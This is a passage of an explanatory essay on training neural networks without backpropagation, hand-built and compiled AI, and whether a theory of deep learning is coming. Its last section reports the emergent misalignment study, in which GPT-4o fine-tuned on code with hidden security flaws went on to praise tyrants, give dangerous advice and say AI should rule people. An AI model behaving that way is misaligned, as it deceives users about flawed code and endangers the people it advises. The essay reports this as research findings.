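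In the one-weight model at w = 1, copies with weights of 1.1 and 0.9 have losses of 7.22 and 8.82. The loss falls by 1.60 as the weight rises by 0.2, which gives a slope of −8, the same as the exact calculation. Two copies are enough for one weight, but most researchers assumed that a model with billions of weights would need far too many.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the better of two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 55.1. They also raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning hardly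 improved it. This advantage may not carry over to other tasks and settings. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found their own version about as good as GRPO on Qwen models.

Gradient descent had already trained all of these models on large amounts of text. Gan and Isola (2026) tested how much this matters in *Neural Thickets* by adding random noise to the weights of pretrained Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often the noise improved its performance on a given task. They then made many random changes to models with up to 8 billion weights, kept the 50 best versions, and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation. However, answering a question took 50 times as much computation as with a single model, and some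 of the gain came from formatting answers better.

Random search doesn't work on untrained networks. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves. Before and after training, they searched near its weights for others that would continue a straight line well. They found none near the untrained weights, but many near the weights trained on a variety of curves. Random search therefore succeeds on language models mostly because of what gradient descent has already done. Pretraining seems to leave a model's weights close to many others that each do well on a different task.

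### Better models from worse copies

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), the parent kept improving even when all 30 copies scored worse than it did, so the search can't have been working by finding a better copy and moving to it.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are a million weights, and the score rises at a rate of 10 in the best direction but curves downwards equally in all directions, with curvature 1. With σ = 0.001, every copy is at a distance of about 1 from the parent, because random vectors with so many entries have almost the same length. Curvature therefore lowers every copy's score by about 0.5, and this amount varies by less than 0.001 between copies. The slope typically raises or lowers the score by 0.01. All the copies are worse than the parent, but their ranking depends almost entirely on how far they moved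 in the best direction.

Combining 30 copies with α = 0.0003 moves the parent about 0.0003 in the best direction, which raises the score by 0.003. The movements in other directions partly cancel, leaving a sideways movement of about 0.055, which lowers the score by 0.0015. The parent's score therefore rises by about 0.0015 overall.

The experiments fit this account. When Dailey and colleagues made σ so small that some copies did beat the parent, training was slower, because noise in the scores drowned out the signal. Moving towards the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than combining them all.

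Sarkar and colleagues proved that the average update approaches the gradient if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. Evolution strategies can therefore succeed by following the gradient without computing it. When they do, their success shows that backpropagation is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that training can work without following the gradient. With few copies, the estimate is extremely noisy. In the example above, the sideways movement is about 180 times as large as the useful movement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that sideways movements can accumulate and carry a model far from its pretrained weights, and recommends searching in a few relevant directions.

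The strongest test is to start from random weights. Dailey and colleagues did this with a 60,000-weight network on MNIST. Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent language model that predicts text one character at a time and has six layers of width 256. To make very large populations practical, they built each copy's noise from products of thin matrices, a method they call EGGROLL. With 1,048,576 copies, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. But the EGGROLL run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two models had different architectures. They also trained the transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, which engineers rarely use for language models.

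### Local learning and Bayesian updating

Other methods remove backpropagation but keep gradients within each layer. Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. *NoProp* (2025) trains each layer separately to recover the correct label from a noisy version of it, and reports better results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than earlier methods that avoid backpropagation. These methods show that a network can learn without sending errors back through all its layers, but we still need to explain what each layer computes.

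*AXIOM* (2025) presents a game-playing system that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. It groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, describes their motion with a set of simple linear rules, and learns which rule applies when objects come close together. It updates its estimates by Bayesian inference after every frame. In the simplest case, this is the same as keeping a running average. If three measurements of a ball's speed average 2.0 and the next is 2.4, the new estimate is 2.1. When no existing rule explains what happened, AXIOM adds one, and it later merges redundant rules.

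After 10,000 steps of play, AXIOM outperformed popular deep reinforcement learning systems on a set of ten games. But its designers also made the games, in which single-coloured shapes follow continuous paths and occasionally interact. AXIOM has much of this structure built in, whereas a neural network has to learn it. AXIOM's rules are easier to inspect than a network's weights, but they don't explain how a network would play.

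### How far these methods have scaled

The table gives the largest tests described above, leaving out models that had already learned by gradient descent.

| Method | Largest test from scratch |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines | Tables with up to 130,000 training examples |
| ReduNet | Handwritten digits |
| Evolution strategies | Character-level language model, 6 layers of width 256 |
| NoProp | CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes |
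| AXIOM | Ten simple games, 10,000 steps each |

Sarkar and colleagues applied evolution strategies to a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 13 to 30 per cent. They also evolved a language model from scratch, which probably has a few million weights. Most developers of the leading commercial models of 2026 don't publish their models' sizes, but the open model Kimi K2 already had about a trillion weights in 2025, more than 100,000 times as many as the model evolved from scratch.

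The arithmetic of random search helps explain the gap. In Dailey and colleagues' analysis, the sideways movement is about √(d/N) times the useful movement, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies, so the two are equal when there are about as many copies as weights. Sarkar and colleagues' largest population was nearly that large. A network with a trillion weights would require scoring about a trillion copies at every step, whereas backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly as much computation as running the network two more times. Fine-tuning can work with 30 copies, probably because most changes to a pretrained model's weights do little harm.

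## Writing intelligence by hand

Recursive feature machines and AXIOM don't use gradient descent, but they still learn from data. People who understood intelligence might be able to write it as an ordinary program, with no search over weights. Programmers have done this for some narrow abilities, and one team has spent decades trying to do it for common sense.

### Deep Blue and Cyc

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by looking ahead and assuming that its opponent would always pick the best reply. If a move allowed replies that left Deep Blue either 3 points ahead or 5 behind, the move was worth −5, because the opponent would pick the second reply. A move that allowed replies leaving it 1 point ahead or level was worth 0, so Deep Blue would prefer that move. It repeated this calculation many moves deep, examining up to 200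 million positions a second. Its engineers wrote a formula to score the positions where the search stopped, using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and set most of the values by hand.

The engineers understood every part of the machine. They could trace any move back to the lines of play and the scores behind it, and calculate what it would have played if it had penalised an exposed king more heavily. They still couldn't predict its moves without running it, because that would have required them to play well enough to beat Kasparov.

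Everyday life has no such exact rules. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements in formal logic that a program could combine. For instance, a program can deduce that Anna is older than Ben from the statements that a mother is older than her child and that Anna is Ben's mother. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading.

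One early test of Cyc used a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc contained the rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as a single object, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while shaving. Engineers can add a rule for this case, but nobody could list all such rules in advance. Lenat estimated in 1986 that the project would need at least 250,000 rules. By 2017, after more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and facts and still couldn't learn on its own by reading. Writing common sense as logical statements therefore takes far more work than Lenat expected, though some other way of writing it might still succeed.

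### Compiling a program into a transformer

A neural network can also implement a hand-written algorithm. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

This RASP program sorts a list of different numbers:

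smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)

place = selector_width(smaller)

output = aggregate(select(place, indices, ==), tokens)

For each number, the first line marks the numbers smaller than it. The second counts them, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0. The third moves each number to its place.

An attention head can do the marking. At each position, a head scores every position in the input, turns the scores into shares with the softmax function, and averages the positions' contents, weighted by those shares. Suppose the input is a start marker followed by 30, 10 and 20. We set the score to 100 for the marker and for any number smaller than the one at the current position, and to 0 for everything else. Since e¹⁰⁰ is enormous compared with e⁰, the positions that score 100 share the attention equally and the rest get practically none.

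A head can only average, so counting takes a trick. If the marker contains a 1 and every other position a 0, the average equals the marker's share:

| Number | Attends to | Marker's share | Smaller numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | marker, 10, 20 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 10 | marker | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | marker, 10 | 1/2 | 1 |

An ordinary layer of neurons turns the shares 1, 1/2 and 1/3 into the counts 0, 1 and 2. In a second attention head, output position 0 gives a score of 100 to the number whose count is 0, position 1 to the number whose count is 1, and so on. The output is 10, 20, 30, and none of the weights came from data. Equal numbers would get the same count and be assigned to the same output position. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by first adding to each number a small multiple of its position.

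Tracr automates these steps. It works out every value each variable could take, gives each variable its own entries in the network's internal vectors, and builds the neurons and attention heads from a library of hand-designed parts. Researchers use the compiled networks to test interpretability tools because they already know how these networks work.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes with code that turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a transformer that simulates it up to a chosen length. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes work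 from 2025 on combining several compiled algorithms in one network. Tracr also leaves out parts of current language models, such as the layers that rescale internal vectors. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) deals with this by compiling exact circuits into the weights of an already trained model.

Transformers can therefore implement many algorithms, but someone must know an algorithm before writing it by hand. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one in any other programming language either.

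### When a language model writes the weights

A language model can now write the algorithm instead of a person. In 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could write working weights for a small network in a single reply, without running any code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Three of Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original report. Its networks did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not simply reproducing weights it had seen.

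The MIT group's Breakout network had 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues examined one of their own networks and found that two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. They gave the weights to two language models, which translated them into Python programs without running the network. Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

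*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found much the same with 20 unpublished games. The language models received each game's source code and had to produce a player for levels they had not seen. The four strongest models' Python programs solved 97 to 100 per cent of episodes. When the models designed their own networks and set the weights, they solved 68 to 90 per cent, and 93 per cent of those weights were zero. In first attempts, whenever a model's network solved at least half the episodes of a game, its Python program did too. Lehmann suggests that the models work out a program first and then express it in weights, but notes that any harder output format could produce the same pattern.

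These networks behave differently from trained ones. In a fixed design with 57,289 weights, random noise of one ten-millionth of the weights' typical size cut the success rate from 51 to 31 per cent. The first round of ordinary reinforcement learning cut it to 4 per cent. The attractive compromise of writing a rough version by hand and improving it through training failed here.

### The case that intelligence can be understood

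Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, think that people could in principle come to understand intelligence. One argument they give in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that claims that science could never explain something have usually turned out wrong. Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life, for example, and the physicist Lord Kelvin still wrote of a "vital principle" in 1903.

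Their second argument is that intelligence has regularities. The brains that evolved when people chipped stone axes can also design nuclear reactors. If every skill needed its own machinery, evolution could not have prepared us to design reactors, so brains must use some general method. They compare intelligence to fire, since chemists can explain why logs burn even though nobody can predict which ember will fly off first.

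Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that people could write a mind by hand. Biologists explained life, but they still cannot design a mouse from scratch. And the general method in brains could be a way of learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, which is less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Genes cannot list those connections one by one, so they must mostly specify how a brain grows and learns. A learning method that fits in a gigabyte may well be short enough to understand, though what a person has learned by the age of thirty may be too much to understand.

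Yudkowsky and Soares likewise concede that a given language model may have no complete and short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand different places in the network. But they argue that one messy mind doesn't show that every mind has to be messy. They also point out that parts of a theory already exist, including Deep Blue's methods and a precise account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

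### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff developed that account in the 1960s. Suppose we have seen a string x of zeros and ones and want to predict the next digit. Solomonoff's method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the string came from, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

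where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of this weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose x is 010101 and only two programs produce output that starts with x. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints these six digits followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98 per cent.

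If the string comes from a program of K bits and we always bet on the digit with more weight behind it, we will be wrong at most K times, however long the string is. For example, if a 1,000-bit program produced all of our observations, we would make at most 1,000 mistakes. This is because each time we are wrong, we can discard at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 (if no program is the beginning of another), and it can't fall below 2^(−K), because the true program always keeps that weight.

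But no computer can carry out the method. To find the weights, we would have to know what every program prints, and some programs run forever without printing the next digit. If a program has printed nothing for a million steps, it might print a digit on the next step or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. We can run more programs for longer, but we can't know how close the resulting estimate is.

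Allowing only programs of exactly 100 bits, with a time limit, would make the calculation possible in principle. There are about 10³⁰ such programs, so testing a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A faster method would need a clever way to search for good programs, and designing one means designing a learning algorithm again. A program's length also depends on the programming language, which is the objection Sterkenburg and colleagues raised against other accounts of simplicity.

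Perfect chess is much easier to define than to build into a machine. The definition is short: look ahead to the end of every possible game. No computer will ever be fast enough to do this, so Deep Blue's engineers had to supply a scoring formula and fast chips. Solomonoff's definition is even further from a working system, because no computer could carry it out exactly even with unlimited time.

### The bitter lesson

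The best-known argument against building in knowledge is historical too. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research. He found that researchers kept building their own understanding into their systems, which helped only at first. As computers became cheaper, these systems were overtaken by general methods that could use more computation, especially search and learning. In the 1970s, for example, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat speech recognition systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Much the same happened in Go and computer vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

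His first example is Deep Blue. Many chess researchers were dismayed that it won by massive search instead of human-like understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same machine as proof that people can fully understand a superhuman AI. Both descriptions are accurate, because a short, well-understood rule can produce very strong play if it runs fast enough. Chess has since moved further in Sutton's direction. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, added a small trained network to score positions, and they later deleted the hand-written scoring formula.

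Sutton's evidence shows which methods won, usually within a few decades, but it doesn't limit what people could work out with more time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares accepts that the fastest route to powerful systems probably won't explain much about how they work, but he denies that this leaves nothing to learn about how they solve problems. Sutton's own examples also contain some human design. He mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the idea that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Still, those who favour hand-built intelligence have to explain why decades of work by able people produced so little that competes with training.

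### Telling cats from dogs

One explanation is that much of what a trained network has learned has no compact form. The usual example is a function that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns "cat" or "dog". A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, and no single number indicates which animal is shown. If the cat moves slightly to the left, nearly all of them change. Pointed ears suggest a cat, but many dogs have them, and the programmer would still have to define an ear in terms of pixels. People tell cats from dogs instantly but cannot say how. In 2007 researchers at Microsoft proposed the task as a test to keep automated programs off websites. By 2014 a trained network could tell the animals apart with about 99 per cent accuracy.

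Goworek and colleagues tried a simpler version, asking Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits without showing it any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and its networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy, recognising most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training the same network gives 97. The averaging method involves no gradient descent and hardly any theory, so most of its advantage over Astra must come from the data. But Astra had only one attempt each time, and a patient engineer who could look at the images would surely do better.

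Facts raise a different difficulty. No principle implies that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so a system must store that fact or look it up. A million unrelated facts of 20 bits each take up 20 million bits, however well the program is written. A hand-written program could look them up in an encyclopedia, so people would have to write only the part that reads and reasons. But reading depends on knowledge that is more like knowing what a cat looks like than knowing the name of a capital, and Cyc never acquired enough of it to read on its own.

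### Programs without a network, found by one

Language models complicate the dispute because they now write programs. The Python players in Lehmann's experiment contain no neural network or trained weights. People can read these programs, which play better than the networks the same models wrote. They show that these games have compact solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the models that found those solutions were trained by gradient descent on huge amounts of text, which fits Sutton's view.

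Calling these programs hand-built intelligence would be misleading, because although people can inspect them, they were written by a network that nobody can explain. The models also had each game's source code, so they had to invent a strategy but not discover the rules. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, similarly thinks that the ability to write weights probably appeared only because the models had trained on earlier experiments by people.

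Soares proposes a strict version of the building test, in which people write by hand small programs that do something only trained systems could do before. A program from a language model could help someone do this if they can learn from it. A program with millions of lines and meaningless variable names would be little better than a list of weights, but many of today's examples are short enough to study. Astra's network for the standard Breakout game scored zero when Goworek and colleagues turned the board upside down. Someone who has read the translated program can see that it looks for the paddle in the wrong row and correct it without asking Astra.

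## The claim that a full theory is coming, and the case against it

The translated Breakout program shows how one network plays one game. Simon and colleagues predict a much broader mathematical theory of how networks train and what they learn, which they call *learning mechanics*, after classical and statistical mechanics in physics. Their April 2026 paper is a proposal, and its fourteen authors are not neutral judges of the evidence, since they include inventors of the neural tangent kernel, the central flow and the patch formula for images.

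### Five kinds of evidence

The paper argues from five observations:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear ones.
2. Taking a quantity such as width to infinity often makes the mathematics simpler while keeping behaviour that real networks show.
3. Simple laws, such as the power laws for loss, describe some overall measurements of very complicated networks.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of *hyperparameters*, the settings an engineer chooses before training, from the rest of the process, as μP does for width and learning rate.
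5. Networks with different designs and training often end up alike, as when a U-Net and a transformer turn the same noise into nearly the same picture.

The solvable networks, the limits and the work on hyperparameters all contain derivations, whereas the empirical laws and the similarities between networks are mostly descriptions of what researchers have observed. These descriptions give a theory something to explain, as Boyle's law did, but they don't guarantee that anybody will explain it. The similarities also depend partly on how they are measured. For example, the internal vectors of language models seem to become more like those of vision models as the language models improve, but Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which this depends heavily on how one compares the vectors.

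The comparison with mechanics is more than a slogan, as the two-weight network f(x) = bax shows. Let x = 1, and let e be the target minus the output. Under gradient flow, with a suitable unit of time,

da/dt = be and db/dt = ae

The quantity a² − b² therefore changes at the rate 2abe − 2abe = 0, so it stays constant throughout training, much as the energy of a frictionless pendulum does. If the weights start at a = 2 and b = 1 and the target is 3, training must end where ab = 3 and a² − b² = 3. We can solve these equations to get the final weights, a ≈ 2.20 and b ≈ 1.36, without following the path in between.

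The constant exists because of a symmetry, which is that doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. In physics, Noether's theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities, and theorists have used this link to find similar constants in nonlinear networks. In ordinary training, finite steps and random batches make these quantities change slightly, in predictable ways.

Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to start from the description of training, with any assumptions about the trained weights eventually explained too. It should make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and cover training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be simple enough to give insight, and useful enough to save engineers most of their trial and error over hyperparameters.

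### Physics, biology and psychology

The theory would still not describe the algorithm inside a particular model, because it concerns the course of training and aggregate quantities such as the average loss. Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into three levels. Learning mechanics would be its physics, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is its psychology.

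The network that learned modular addition illustrates the division. A psychologist of networks would report that it suddenly began to answer new questions correctly. A biologist would examine its internal workings and find the rotating angles. A physicist would try to derive why training produces waves and which waves it produces.

Simon is a fellow at Imbue, an AI company that supports the research. In an interview Imbue published, he defends the lowest level by analogy with the brain. He argues that nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics, even though explaining thought from quantum physics alone would be very hard. The paper also states the hope that the theory will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, by explaining how the mechanisms researchers find came to be there. For instance, interpretability researchers usually assume that a network represents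 each concept as a direction among its internal vectors, and a theory of training could show when that should be true.

Physics has been a mature science for centuries, but biologists still have to dissect organisms. If the analogy holds, even a complete learning mechanics would leave most questions about a given language model to the people who examine that model.

### The quarrel over alchemy

Well before language models became famous, people were complaining that practice had outrun theory. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for earlier work with Ben Recht on kernel methods. Synced (2017) reported that he said machine learning had "become alchemy".

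One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Engineers used it widely and said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. Rahimi objected that nobody had established this. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random disturbances to networks with batch normalisation, making the distributions unsteady again. The networks still trained about as well as before, so the usual explanation was probably wrong.

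Yann LeCun, who was at Facebook and had helped to invent convolutional networks, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone understood them in theory, as with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from another of his remarks, that people who use only the methods that theory covers are like someone who looks for lost keys where the light is good.

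Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, said that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach newcomers what experienced researchers knew, not mathematics for its own sake. He and Recht added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had meant alchemy as a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for the more important systems that people had begun to build. He and several colleagues later recommended removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which matter. Kalra and Barkeshli's tests of μP, for example, traced most of its benefit to the embedding layer.

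The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun's history gives no reason to think that a theory won't come, since thermodynamics did eventually follow the steam engine. Simon and colleagues use steam engines and aeroplanes to argue that one will come, while conceding that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". But these examples include only technologies that later acquired a theory, so they don't show how often a technology never gets one.

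### Decades of effort and very simple models

Theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without producing a general theory, and many have lost hope. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* blames the 2016 random-label experiment more than any other result for ending the field's optimism. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* expresses a strong suspicion that no full theory exists.

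Simon and colleagues answer that the great practical successes are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They also think the work has changed from proving what is possible to measuring what happens, so theorists can find out quickly when they are wrong. In the Imbue interview, Simon adds that methods for training large models have settled enough for scientists to study them.

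These replies show that past failure isn't decisive. They are weaker as reasons to expect success, since more people and better instruments can also help researchers discover that their subject is too messy for a full theory. The paper offers a better test by listing ten open problems and forecasting that a theory will solve them within about a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture. The forecast will look poor if that is still impossible in 2036.

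The next objection is that theorists have solved only systems far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree, and expect that extending the theory to language models will take considerable time. Meanwhile, they hope for "local theories" of single parts, such as rules for scaling hyperparameters, better optimisers, and kernel methods for tracing an output back to the training examples that influenced it.

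Whether the local theories will ever combine into one depends partly on what the paper calls the *discretization hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a real network is a coarse approximation to an infinite one, and that making it bigger mainly reduces the error. Similarly, when engineers calculate the flow of air over a wing, they divide the air into small cells, and smaller cells bring the answer closer to the true, continuous flow. According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit of finite size that can't be had in any other way would refute the hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely.

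### What the theory has been good for

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some theory will probably emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that theorists have mostly re-derived effects that experimenters had already found, and reports that engineers who train language models have not found the results helpful. The main exception is μP, but one can get its rules by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer prefers the example of superposition, where much easier mathematics was enough. Simple models of how networks pack many features into few dimensions led to sparse autoencoders, tools for separating those features, and at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production.

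Critics are largely right that theorists have been re-deriving known effects. Experimenters saw the circle of months, the edge of stability and the waves in modular addition before anyone derived them. But explaining a known fact still has value if the explanation also predicts numbers that were not put into it. Kamb and Ganguli, for example, set out to explain the known fact that image generators make new pictures, and their formula also predicted the individual pictures.

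Three days later the same reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then read the earlier papers Yang had built on. Researchers at Google had already worked out how signals spread layer by layer through very wide random networks, and Yang extended their mathematics. So at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. Simon told Imbue that companies used μP a good deal around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people think about scaling. Neither he nor the reviewer provides company documents, so it is hard to know how much μP has contributed to the largest models.

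The reviewer did not withdraw the objection about breadth. Learning mechanics wouldn't reveal the algorithm a particular network had learned, and nobody could use it to audit that network, so even a complete success would fall short of a theory of deep learning. This is partly a dispute about a title, since Simon and colleagues disclaim the same ambitions. But it matters in practice because they list AI safety among the main reasons for the programme, and people who worry about safety usually want to know what a particular model will do.

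### A theory of the data

One reader commenting on *Quick Paper Review* concluded instead that the missing complexity is probably in the data, because theorists now know a lot about learning and that knowledge still helps very little with the leading language models. The reader compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work shows how much of the brain's complexity must lie in their arrangement.

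We can't yet say much about that structure. Writing a program in Ruby is obviously more like writing one in Python than like designing a jet turbine, and a model trained on one language should learn the other more easily. But given only a loss function for each of the three tasks, we would have no principled way to tell which two were most alike.

The reviewer was unconvinced. Theory was also sophisticated in 2016 and failed then, so its failure now is weak evidence about where the answer lies. A theory of data might be no more useful. Generalisation also depends on the learner as well as the data, since something that cannot learn will not generalise from any amount of text.

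Simon and colleagues want both theories and consider them one project. The image generators are evidence for this view, because the generators' behaviour depended on both the training pictures and the architecture.

Others would replace the mathematics used to study learning. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory starts from the wrong assumptions, and that a useful theory will probably have to build on singular learning theory. Simon and colleagues see singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal. Critics in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* doubt that its formula for large datasets is accurate when a network has more weights than examples. Defenders reply that such formulas often work outside the range where they have been proved, and that the question has to be settled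 by experiment.

### Computations with no short account

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, gives a reason to doubt the assumption, shared by most people in these disputes, that there is a theory to find. He relies on *computational irreducibility*, the idea that the results of some processes can't be calculated any faster than by running them.

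Two simple rules show the difference. Each starts with a row of cells with a single 1 among zeros and computes every later row from the one before. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. In Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's previous value if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of that value.

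Rule 90 has a shortcut. After any number of steps that is a power of two, the row contains exactly two 1s, at its far ends, so we know the row after 1,048,576 steps without computing the others. Under Rule 30, the middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and nobody has found a way to get its millionth value that avoids most of the work of computing the rows in between. (Nobody has proved that there isn't one.)

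Wolfram replaced neurons with grids of cells that follow such rules. He altered the grids at random and kept the changes that did not worsen the results. The grids learned simple tasks, but mostly in ways that had no visible plan. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones. The builder tries stones until they fit, and the best account of the wall may be a list of which stone went where. His publisher, Wolfram Media, summarises his view by saying that training depends less on "hidden design" than on sampling complexity.

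If Wolfram is right, that is a bigger problem for interpretability than for learning mechanics. There may be no shortcut for predicting the path of each molecule in a gas either, yet Boyle's law holds. Similarly, about half the cells in Rule 30's middle column seem to be 1s, although their order looks random. Wolfram expects irreducible systems to have such pockets of regularity. So a theory of averages could still hold even if no trained network contained a simple algorithm.

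Wolfram's grids also show only that training *can* find computations without a plan. The modular addition network could have learned such a computation, but it learned to use trigonometry. However, modular addition has a tidy structure that most human writing lacks. Wolfram's argument is most worrying for behaviours that depend on millions of details of the training text.

### If AI systems get there first

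Some people see little point in building a theory slowly when AI systems may soon do it faster. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, and that a breakthrough is more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. The reviewer thought this was their weakest answer, mainly because it assumes without argument that theory is already useful.

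As of October 2026, no AI system has produced a general theory of how networks train. Language models have done smaller, related tasks, such as writing the weights of the Breakout networks and translating some of those weights into Python. These tasks are engineering and reverse engineering, but the same skills could help a theorist. The objection concerns who will find the theory, and the forecast in the paper's title would still come true if an AI system produced a derivation that people could follow and test.

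### A behaviour that experiment found first

We can also test current theory on a behaviour of large models that people badly want to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each one, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should rule over people. On eight selected questions it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

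Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a class on computer security. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has thought about misaligned AI for longer than almost anyone, wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the effect either. He thought it might be good news, because it suggested that models store many good qualities together.

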